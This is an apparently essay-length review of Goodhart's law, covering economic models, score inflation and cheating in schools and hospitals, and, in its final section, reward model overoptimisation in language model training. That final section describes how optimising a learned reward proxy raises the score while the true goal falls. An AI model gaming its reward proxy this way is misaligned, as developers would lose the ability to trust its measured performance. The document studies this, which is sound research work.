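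Actual Balance comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. The theorem shows that optimising leads to a state where the omitted factor is at its minimum, and the condition is that all such states are worse than where we began. The argument is valid, but whether it applies depends on the case. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It can perhaps gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But Actual Balance requires that if its papers become as insignificant as papers can be, no number of them will leave it better off than it is today. That seems right for a department that does decent work now, but much less obvious for one that hardly publishes.

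Neth also measures the loss from optimising a proxy. In the two-factor example, the state it leads to is 2.40 worse on the true goal than the best state, and this is the most it would be worth giving up to learn the true goal and maximise that instead. Compared with the starting state, optimising the proxy leads to a loss of 1.75 from $(3, 3)$ but a small gain of 0.25 from $(2, 2)$.

All these results are about the end of the process. The model doesn't restrict what happens before then, so the decline may begin at once or only after a long improvement. Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when things start getting worse, which we can do only if we notice the decline.

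### How good is the usual starting point?

In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth argues that over-optimisation does so much harm in practice because we usually start near the frontier. In his example of the Soviet nail factory, the value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails, but the factory pursues only number.

When a change to a factory improves one thing and harms nothing, everybody agrees to make it. The changes that are left involve trade-offs, which the sales and quality departments argue about until they compromise. By then the factory is on the frontier, where raising one factor must lower another. If the factory had instead picked its mould at random, trying to make more nails would do little harm at first. The mould would be as likely to be too big as too small, and if it was making giant useless nails, a smaller one would improve both the number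 and the size.

The goal can still improve for a while, because the original compromise may have been a poor one. For example, a factory may be taking too much care over each nail and making too few. In the two-factor example, $(2, 4)$ is on the frontier and the goal there is 6. Pursuing happiness from that point raises the goal to 6.64, after which it falls to 6 at $(4, 2)$ and then to 4.25. From $(0, 0)$, the same pursuit raises the goal from 0 to 4.25 and never lowers it.

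This also helps explain why people trust a proxy that later fails. Below the frontier, more happiness goes with a better world, so anyone who collects data there will find that the proxy works. In a discussion under the essay, a reader proposes a version of the two-factor example in which the frontier is a circle, and the reply is that the proxy looks good only when the inside of the circle is included.

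Whether an omitted factor matters also depends on which decision the proxy is guiding. Suppose the factory is deciding how many machines to install, and machines affect the value of its output only through the number of nails. Then the number of nails is a good proxy, even though it ignores size and strength. It fails for choosing moulds, because a mould changes both the number and the size of the nails. Wentworth would therefore have us ask whether an action can affect the goal other than through the proxy.

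His claim about starting points is plausible, but he offers no data for it. Most organisations have probably missed some ways to improve one factor without making another worse, and new technology can create more by moving the frontier outwards. The trade-off models also treat factors as if we could exchange them freely, when many actions raise several at once. A school that hires better teachers will improve its test scores and much else. As long as the easiest ways to raise the proxy are actions of this kind, the goal rises too. Under more pressure, people search further and are more likely to find actions that raise only the score.

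### When the scarce resource is attention

Economists have studied the same problem in pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. The scarce resource is the worker's time and attention, and the optimisation pressure is the share of pay that depends on measured performance.

They begin with a debate at the time over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

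Suppose that a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking. The benefit to the school is $B(t_1, t_2)$ and the cost to the teacher is $C(t_1, t_2)$. The test measures only $t_1$, and the school pays a fixed salary plus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. If the test is accurate, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

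$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the school gains from a little more of each kind of teaching. The fraction, which comes from the second derivatives of the teacher's costs, is how much higher-order teaching she drops for each extra unit of basic skills. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching it displaces. If an extra hour of basic skills is worth 3, an hour of higher-order teaching is worth 2, and each extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of higher-order teaching, the best rate is 2. If it displaces an hour and a half, the best rate is zero. When the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, any positive rate should be lower. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, the fraction is negative, and the school should pay more for test scores than they are worth in themselves.

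The formula implies a quality-versus-effort curve. In the simplest version, where benefits are linear in effort and costs are quadratic, the combined gain to the school and the teacher is a parabola in the bonus rate $\alpha$. The gain rises up to the best rate and then falls. At twice the best rate, it is the same as with no bonus, and beyond that the bonus does more harm than good.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that it is sometimes best to offer no bonus. Their example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the helpfulness of his advice. They assume that the job is worthless if he neglects these entirely, that he finds an hour of work equally burdensome whatever he spends it on, and that he is willing to work some hours without any incentive.

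Now the owner offers a bonus for finishing on time, however small. Only the hours the builder spends on speed raise his pay, so he spends every hour on speed and the job is worthless. With a flat fee, he doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he is willing to do as the owner asks. A penalty for finishing on time would be no better, since he would then neglect speed altogether and work less. So the flat fee is best. This holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk, which matters because economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

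The collapse is sudden because the example assumes that all hours are alike to the builder. A builder who takes some pride in detail would shift his attention gradually, as the teacher does. The flat fee also works only if people do some work unprompted. Economists often assume that they won't, but Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly drop that assumption.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to practices that fit the model, though they don't test it. Contracts for remodelling homes seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt people's lives. Contracts for commercial buildings often include one, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void such a clause. In fast food, franchise holders keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales,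 while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchise holder also profits from the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, and so has a reason to protect it that a manager on a sales bonus would lack.

An employer who wants strong incentives can also redesign the jobs. In the model, it is best to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, who is paid by results, and the rest to another, who is paid mostly by salary.

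In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation continues until the omitted factor reaches its limit, unless somebody intervenes. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's, the employer chooses how strong to make the incentive, and the worker settles at a level of effort that may leave the unmeasured task done reasonably well. A fixed and incomplete measure can therefore do lasting good in this second model, if the incentive is weak enough.

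### Other routes to a decline

A goal can also get worse for reasons unrelated to a budget. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the ways a proxy fails into four groups, which Garrabrant first proposed in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The "regressional" group covers high scores that are partly luck, which needn't lower the goal. The other three groups, "extremal", "causal" and "adversarial", each include ways for the goal to get worse.

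In the extremal group, optimisation leads to states unlike any that people had seen when they chose the proxy, and the relationship they learned between the proxy and the goal may be too simple. Suppose the goal is $G = M - M^2/100$, where $M$ is the proxy. Someone who has seen only values of $M$ up to 5 will find that $G$ and $M$ differ by at most 0.25, and may well take them to be equal. But $G$ peaks at 25 when $M$ is 50, and falls back to zero when $M$ reaches 100.

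Or the relationship itself may change at some point. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than it does above the layer of air that the ground affects, so a rule that is correct within that layer fails above it. The feasible frontier is arguably a change of this type, since happiness can increase without reducing beauty until the frontier is reached, after which any further increase reduces beauty. The heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, which *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies to the training of AI models, are another example.

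The causal group covers proxies that correlate with the goal but don't cause it. A teacher who changes her pupils' grades or trains them in test technique makes the grades less informative but doesn't necessarily harm their learning. Other interventions do harm the goal, as when someone chooses a site from wind measurements and then builds so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

The goal also falls if raising the proxy uses something that the goal needs. Neth extends the trade-off model to this case. Suppose that we care only about happiness and use beauty as the proxy, because the two have gone together in the past. The first theorem still applies, since its proof requires only the proxy, not the goal, to increase with its own factors. Starting from $(3, 3)$, happiness does not improve even at first. It stays at 3 until the spare budget runs out and then falls to 0.

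Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in the adversarial group, which involves other people with their own aims. In their model, a regulator selects for high values of $M_R = G_R + X$, where $G_R$ is the regulator's goal and $X$ is an error. Someone else wants $G_A$ and selects for high values of $G_A \cdot X$. If $X$ is as often negative as positive, that product is useless as a guide to $G_A$. But once the regulator has kept only the cases with high $M_R$, $X$ tends to be positive, so the product becomes a good guide. The regulator's selection therefore makes it easier for the other party to get $G_A$, which leaves the regulator with less of $G_R$.

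Incentives can create the adversary. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill them and collect it, which left more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call the story "supposed", and the mechanism they describe doesn't depend on whether it happened. Before the reward, nobody bred cobras and the number of dead ones depended on how many people hunted, so an official looking at the figures had no reason to consider breeding as a factor. The reward gave people a reason to look for other ways to raise the count, and they found breeding.

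## What has happened when people were judged by numbers?

When pay, jobs or reputations depend on a number, the number usually improves more than the goal it stands for. Sometimes the goal improves too, and in a few well-documented cases it gets worse.

Campbell's anecdotes were about indicators that had already gone wrong, so they can't show how often this happens. We need an audit measure, or a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the incentive, to estimate that. Most studies with either one are about schools, because pupils often sit several tests of the same subject and only one of them has consequences for their teachers.

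### How scores inflate without cheating

A school test is a small sample from a large subject. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, treats both the test and the subject as weighted collections of many elements. If $p_i$ is how well pupils do on element $i$, we can write the score $S$ and the goal $G$ as

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,p_i, \qquad G = \sum_i v_i\,p_i,$$

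where $w_i$ is the element's weight in the test and $v_i$ is its importance in the subject. Because tests are short, many important elements have a weight of zero in any given year, which makes them omitted factors.

Suppose a subject has two equally important halves and the test covers only the first. Teachers move lesson time from the second half to the first, and pupils gain 10 points on the first half and lose 4 on the second. Their test score rises by 10, while their knowledge of the whole subject rises by 3, the average of the two changes. The improvement on the tested half is real, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of the whole subject will overstate the pupils' progress by 7 points. If they had lost 12 points on the second half, their score would still have risen by 10, but their knowledge of the whole subject would have fallen by 1.

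Koretz calls this shift of effort *reallocation*. He distinguishes it from *coaching*, practice on incidental features of a test, such as the format of its questions. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested that pupils memorise the most common whole-number solutions to Pythagoras' theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who does that can answer a question on the theorem without understanding it, so even the score for that topic is too high.

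E. F. Lindquist, an early designer of achievement tests, predicted this in 1951, a quarter of a century before Campbell's paper and at a time when very little depended on the scores. He warned that widespread use of a test would weaken its correlation with what it was meant to indicate, because the tested behaviour tends to become "the real objective of instruction".

The usual way to detect score inflation is to compare gains on the rewarded test with gains on an unrewarded one. If pupils have learned more of the subject, they should do better on any reasonable test of it. Gains can differ for other reasons, such as one test matching the curriculum more closely, so Koretz treats only a large gap as a sign of inflation. He concludes that inflation is common and often very large. But he says there are few studies, because officials usually have no incentive to make them possible. He also says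 researchers have looked at places where the gains seemed suspiciously large.

### Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools according to whether each year's pupils outscored those before them. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, cite an estimate by Koretz that the scheme raised scores on the rewarded test by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations but had much smaller effects on an unrewarded test. A gain of 0.5 standard deviations would move a middle-ranked pupil past about a fifth of the others.

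One unrewarded test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils across the United States and has no consequences for their schools. Education Week (2008) reports that between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores (ages nine and ten) rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz called the state gains "bogus". So the proxy rose, apparently without an improvement in reading, though a slight fall over two years is weak evidence that children were reading worse.

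RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, by Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined how much of Kentucky's improvement was real. In an earlier survey, described in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers had attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to any improvement in knowledge or skills. Their answer is more believable because it didn't make them look good.

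Teaching to a good test can still inflate scores, though people often argue that it does no harm. Kentucky's test was based on the state's own curriculum standards, yet its scores showed some of the most serious inflation on record. Koretz told Education Week that this happens because even a well-matched test leaves out material that matters, and because teachers can predict roughly what next year's version will contain.

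From 1994, Texas used its state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to help decide whether pupils graduated and to help judge schools and teachers. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions afterwards and wrote very similar ones for the next year.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared gains on the state test, TAAS, with gains on the national test, NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on racial group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country. Eighth-grade maths scores also showed very large gains on TAAS but ordinary gains on NAEP.

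In fourth-grade maths, by contrast, NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend. TAAS scores rose by much more over an overlapping period, so the proxy was inflated but the goal also improved. It is less clear whether the state's accountability system caused the improvement, because the NAEP gain was measured from two years before TAAS was in full use.

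The inflation also hid who was benefiting. On NAEP, white fourth-graders outscored Black fourth-graders in reading by an average of a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly more than in 1994. On TAAS, the gap was about half as large and shrinking fast, and state officials took credit for closing it. The smaller, shrinking gap may be partly due to TAAS being too easy for the best pupils, who had no room to improve. But that would have reduced the gains on TAAS, so it can't explain why they were so much larger than on NAEP.

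Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the pupils had taken TAAS. Pupils who did well on TAAS maths tended to do well on a different maths test, with a correlation of 0.46, but the correlation between schools' average scores on the two tests was only 0.02. School averages weren't too noisy to compare, because the three other tests, which carried no rewards, had school-level correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. Schools with more poor pupils did worse on these tests, as they do nearly everywhere, but not on TAAS. We would expect this if the schools under the most pressure did the most drilling. Klein and colleagues warn against generalising from these 20 schools, which were all in one part of the state and weren't chosen to be representative.

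Their paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. It seemed to contradict another team at the same research organisation, RAND, led by David Grissmer, which had praised Texas for its NAEP results. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* covers the dispute. Grissmer's team compared Texas with other states after allowing for differences between their pupils, while Klein's team compared growth on the state's own test with growth on NAEP. The two findings are compatible, because a state can do well on NAEP while scores on its own test overstate how fast it is improving.

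In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states besides Texas, including some with quite different kinds of tests.

### Chicago, and how much is cheating

In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils with low scores on the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills and put 71 elementary schools on probation. Teachers in those schools were extremely worried about their jobs. Scores rose substantially, but a change in who attended the city's schools could have had the same effect, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*.

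Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) addressed this problem by comparing Chicago with its own earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. The rise in scores held up. But younger pupils did no better than before on a low-stakes state exam, and the gains were largest in the skills that the rewarded test used. Schools also put more pupils into special education and spent less time on science and social studies, which didn't count. Moving time between subjects doesn't make a maths score misleading, as Koretz notes, but it is a real loss if science matters to the goal.

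Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for classrooms where scores jumped unexpectedly and pupils' answers showed suspicious patterns. The data covered pupils from the third to the seventh grade, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*. Serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, and its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. This is good evidence for Campbell's claim about corruption of the indicator, because it links the amount of cheating to the strength of the incentive.

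An online article, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that researchers have blamed teaching to the test for score gains that owe more to cheating. Its title refers to a time in the 1980s when nearly every American state reported that its pupils scored above the national average. The article calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant", and the first item it lists is an old study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests.

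The complaint about that study is fair, but the evidence from Kentucky, Texas and Chicago comes from named places and named tests. Cheating on the scale found in Chicago is also too rare to account for gains like Kentucky's. If 5% of classrooms cheated and each raised its scores by one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. A rise of 0.5 would require cheating in half of all classrooms. Chicago's 4–5% is a minimum, and Kentucky's rate may have been different, but it would have to be much higher to explain the gains.

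Gaming can also be harmless. Glewwe and colleagues cite David Figlio and Joshua Winicki, who found that Virginia school districts put more calories in lunches on days when pupils took important tests.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

Kentucky, Texas and Chicago adopted their schemes for their own reasons, so we can never be sure what their pupils would have learned otherwise. In western Kenya, a charity offered prizes to the teachers of 50 primary schools chosen at random from 100, so Glewwe and colleagues could fairly compare them with the other 50. Teachers could win a suit, a tea set or bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. The prizes depended on the average score of a school's pupils on the government's district exams.

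To stop teachers from gaming the prizes by pushing weak pupils out, the charity counted everyone enrolled at the start and gave very low marks to pupils who missed the exam. As an audit measure, it also ran its own exam in all 100 schools, with no prizes attached. The two groups of schools did not differ significantly before the programme began. Afterwards the prize schools differed from the others as follows.

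| Difference from comparison schools | Year 1 | Year 2 | After the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Pupils taking the government exam (percentage points) | 6.4 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| Score on the government exam (standard deviations) | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Score on the charity's exam (standard deviations) | 0.09 | 0.02 | – |
| Pupils dropping out (percentage points) | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

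Glewwe and colleagues worked out where the 0.22 came from. The formula gave an absent pupil 15 points in each of six subjects and zero in English, an average of about 12.9. Pupils who took the exams averaged 38, so each absentee who turned up and scored at that level added about 25 points, or roughly two standard deviations, to the school's total. With 7 more pupils in every 100 taking the exam, this accounts for 0.144. Scores also rose by 0.136 after an adjustment for earlier results, and since 59% of pupils took the exam, this added another 0.080.

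Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from more pupils taking the exam. These pupils were already enrolled, since the dropout rate hardly changed. The charity had given absent pupils a low mark to protect weak pupils, but this made getting more pupils to take the exam the easiest way to raise the score.

Teachers missed about one day in five both before and during the prize programme. Three-quarters of those interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no difference. The number of extra sessions to prepare for the exams did increase. Pupils in prize schools also improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer, probably because teachers told them never to leave a blank.

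The trial shows an inflated proxy and little sign of progress on the goal, but it doesn't show harm. Even the lack of progress is uncertain, because the difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant, so the trial could have missed a moderate gain in learning. The prizes were also explicitly temporary, and Glewwe and colleagues accept that a permanent scheme might have given teachers more reason to put effort into long-run learning.

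### The Indian trial

Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman got a better result from a trial in 300 rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They offered teachers in 200 of the schools bonuses for improving their pupils' scores in maths and language, and they looked for distortion. *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011) reports that after two years pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the other schools.

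Scores also rose in science and social studies, by 0.11 and 0.18, although teachers earned no bonus for those subjects. This suggests that they had not raised scores in the rewarded subjects by neglecting everything else. Pupils also did better on unfamiliar questions designed to test whether they understood the ideas. As in Kenya, teachers were no more likely to turn up for work, but they held more preparation sessions.

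Glewwe and colleagues, writing about an earlier version of the results, cautioned that some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple-choice, so tricks learned in preparation sessions may have helped with those too. They also suggested that Indian teachers may have had different training, or that bonuses for an individual teacher's results may encourage more serious effort than a prize shared by a whole school.

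Another explanation comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a bonus for one task harms another only if effort on the first makes the second harder. A child who can hardly read will learn little science, so better language teaching may improve the child's science more than the lost science lesson would have. In that case, science, the omitted factor, improves along with the proxy. This seems most likely where basic skills are poor, and less likely in a school where every pupil already reads well and the only way to raise the score is to practise for the test.

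### Waiting times in English hospitals

Between 2001 and 2005 the English health service gave hospitals and ambulance services star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets. Managers who missed the targets risked public embarrassment and losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood describe large reported improvements. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department, for example, fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

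They also collected cases of gaming. Official inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to under eight minutes, the target for life-threatening calls. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, staff met the target for new patients by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The omitted factor got worse as the measured one improved, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

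Bevan and Hood had no comparison group, and we can't tell from the cases they collected how typical Bristol was. Steven Kelman and John Friedman studied a single target, the four-hour limit in emergency departments, across English hospitals. They tested for the side effects that critics had predicted, gaming and reduced effort elsewhere in the hospital. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), they report dramatic improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of those side effects.

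The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different targets. The harm in Bristol came from a target that staff could meet by taking appointments away from other patients. An emergency department can also delay some patients to speed up others, but a shorter wait is a large part of what emergency patients want, so the emergency target was closer to its goal. Even so, Kelman and Friedman could only test for side effects that appeared in hospital data, and an average over many hospitals can hide a few where something went badly wrong.

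### Pay for quantity in a factory

A factory is a good place to test for harm, because inspectors can both count the output and check its quality. Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka ran an experiment in Chinese factories, with 126 workers and more than 2,200 observations. Workers received a bonus for each extra unit they produced, regardless of quality.

Workers offered a bonus for quantity produced more, but the quality fell. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018) reports that both effects were much stronger among workers whose basic pay was a flat wage than among those already on piece rates. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a builder who divides his time sensibly for a flat fee, but not once he is paid for speed. Workers on piece rates already had a reason to favour quantity, so the bonus changed their behaviour less.

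The experiment is strong evidence that people sacrifice an unmeasured factor for a measured one, but the drop in quality doesn't show that the factory did worse overall. The owners got more units as well as more faulty ones, so whether they lost overall depends on what a fault costs them.

### Why it is a tendency and not a law

Under a literal reading of Campbell's law, distortion grows whenever people rely more on an indicator. The Indian bonuses and the four-hour target are hard to reconcile with this. In both cases a number suddenly mattered much more, and researchers looked for damage to the activity it measured but found none.

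A defender of Campbell's law could say that the studies with good results ended too soon. The Kenyan case gives this some support, since teachers took a year to learn how the prizes worked, and the effect on the formula grew in the second year. But if every good result only means that the distortion hasn't arrived yet, no evidence could count against the law. It is more useful to treat the law as a tendency and ask when it is strong.

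The distortion doesn't simply grow with the size of the official reward. Koretz notes that the first study to identify score inflation took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no formal penalties like today's. The ways people can raise the number seem to matter at least as much. Kenyan teachers could raise theirs by persuading pupils to sit an exam, and eye specialists could do so by cancelling appointments. The same incentive may do good where the easiest way to raise the number is to do the job better.

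The pressure may not last either. In the 1970s many American states announced that pupils would have to pass a test to graduate, then set low pass marks and allowed plenty of retakes. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes the same pattern in later waves of reform, where unrealistic goals give way to growing flexibility. The review still lists inflated scores, a narrowed curriculum, cheating and "triage" among the usual side effects. Triage means concentrating on the pupils whose results are most likely to change the school's rating.

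### Two kinds of pressure on the same test

Nearly all of these studies compare results with and without an incentive, or before and after one was introduced. That gives two points on the quality-versus-effort curve, too few to show a rise followed by a fall. Even if the incentive improved results on the goal, a stronger one might have worsened them.

David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks studied the same Texas accountability system that Klein and colleagues had criticised. The state rated high schools partly by how many pupils passed the TAAS test, so a few more passes mattered much more to a school near a rating threshold than to one far from it. Deming and colleagues used each year group's earlier scores to predict how close its school would be to a threshold, then compared year groups within the same school. They followed the pupils into adulthood and used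 college degrees and earnings at 25 as audit measures, which teachers could not coach.

Texas schools that risked the lowest rating raised their pupils' scores. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016) reports that years later those pupils were more likely to have completed a four-year degree, and they earned more. Test scores in Texas were inflated in general, but the pressure to raise them still had lasting benefits for some pupils, so an inflated measure does not prove that the incentive behind it failed.

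Pressure to reach a *higher* rating had no benefit overall, and it seriously harmed low-scoring pupils, who went on to get fewer degrees and earn less. Many schools under this pressure seem to have moved low-scoring pupils into special education, where their results didn't count towards the rating. A school near the bottom has so many failing pupils that it has to teach some of them to pass, but a school near the top has only a few and may find it easier to exclude them than to teach them.

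The two groups of schools differed in more than the amount of pressure, so this may not be a curve that rises and then falls, although it looks like one. The groups had different pupils and different thresholds to reach, and schools near the top weren't necessarily trying harder than those near the bottom. To trace the curve, we would need to increase the pressure in small steps, keep everything else the same, and measure the goal at each step.

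## What shape does the curve take when it can be measured directly?

In machine-learning experiments, quality often rises and then falls as optimisation pressure increases, but it can also level off, keep rising or fall almost from the start. These experiments give the cleanest evidence on the curve's shape because researchers can vary the pressure alone and keep checking a stand-in for the goal. They can't do this with a school system, which would have to be rerun many times with only the size of the bonus changed.

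Most of the experiments use a *reward model*, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. Developers of language models use its score as a proxy for what people want. One way to raise the score is *reinforcement learning*, which trains the language model by trial and error to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Another is best-of-n selection, which takes $n$ answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

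### A model in place of human judgement

Researchers had often seen the goal fall as a proxy for it was optimised, but had not measured the fall carefully, because asking people to judge enough answers costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the goal. They used it to choose between the answers in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. Then they optimised a smaller model's score, the proxy, and measured the gold score as they did so.

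They measured pressure by how far the language model's answers had moved from where they started. *KL divergence* measures the difference between two probability distributions. It takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, and averages this over the answers that the optimised system gives. If nothing has changed, it is zero. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, with natural logarithms:

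$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d$, as their distance. This distance grows very slowly as the search widens, from 1.18 for the best of 10 answers to 2.43 for the best of 1,000 and 3.16 for the best of 60,000.

With the starting gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted their results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

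The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the goal improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strong the later decline is.

The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance the score is back to zero, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no selection. If the score peaked when choosing the best of 10 answers, for example, the gain would be gone by about the best of 740. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

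Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The exact form of the other formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies that formula to training methods that use no separate reward model, with the judgements of another language model, GPT-4, as the goal. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

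The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the scores on single questions are much more erratic. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". The top answer of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score below zero. The top answer of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than the sponge. Most people would disagree, which shows that the gold model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement.

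Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the goal would keep rising if the errors were of that kind. Random errors with heavy tails could make it fall, but Gao and colleagues suspect that it fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They didn't test this explanation separately.

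### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning $\alpha$ stayed about the same, so the peak moved outwards and became higher. More data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same data four times made no difference.

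A language model five times as large started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Where the score peaks therefore seemed to depend more on the proxy's quality than on the model's ability, though Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes.

The earlier study found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as large as the one in the earlier study, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.53 to 3.55. Growth in line with $\log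 M$ fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact rule is still uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

Their theory also says how much pressure a given amount of data can support. If gold scores are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the data, extra pressure can't raise this limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing $K$ only as fast as $\log(pM)$.

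The theory sets an upper limit on the gold score but doesn't predict a decline. The proof that this limit can nearly be reached uses a proxy equal to the expected gold score given the comparisons, which is the kind of corrected estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend. Optimising such a proxy harder can't lower the gold score on average. A shortage of data is therefore not enough to cause a decline unless the proxy also differs from that expected score, as real reward models evidently do.

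A more accurate proxy isn't always better to optimise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the goal can rise more slowly when training uses a reward model that ranks more pairs of answers correctly than when it uses a less accurate one. Gao and colleagues had earlier found weak evidence, however, that reward models with equal prediction errors hold up equally well when optimised.

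### How often the goal falls, and when to stop

Gao and colleagues studied one kind of task, while Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the decline in thousands of small simulated worlds, such as a grid that an agent has to cross. They generated pairs of reward functions at random, took one as the goal and blended it with the other in different proportions to make proxies of varying quality. In 19.3% of their 30,400 results, the score on the goal rose and then fell. This figure depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail, but the results do show that an imperfect proxy often causes no decline.

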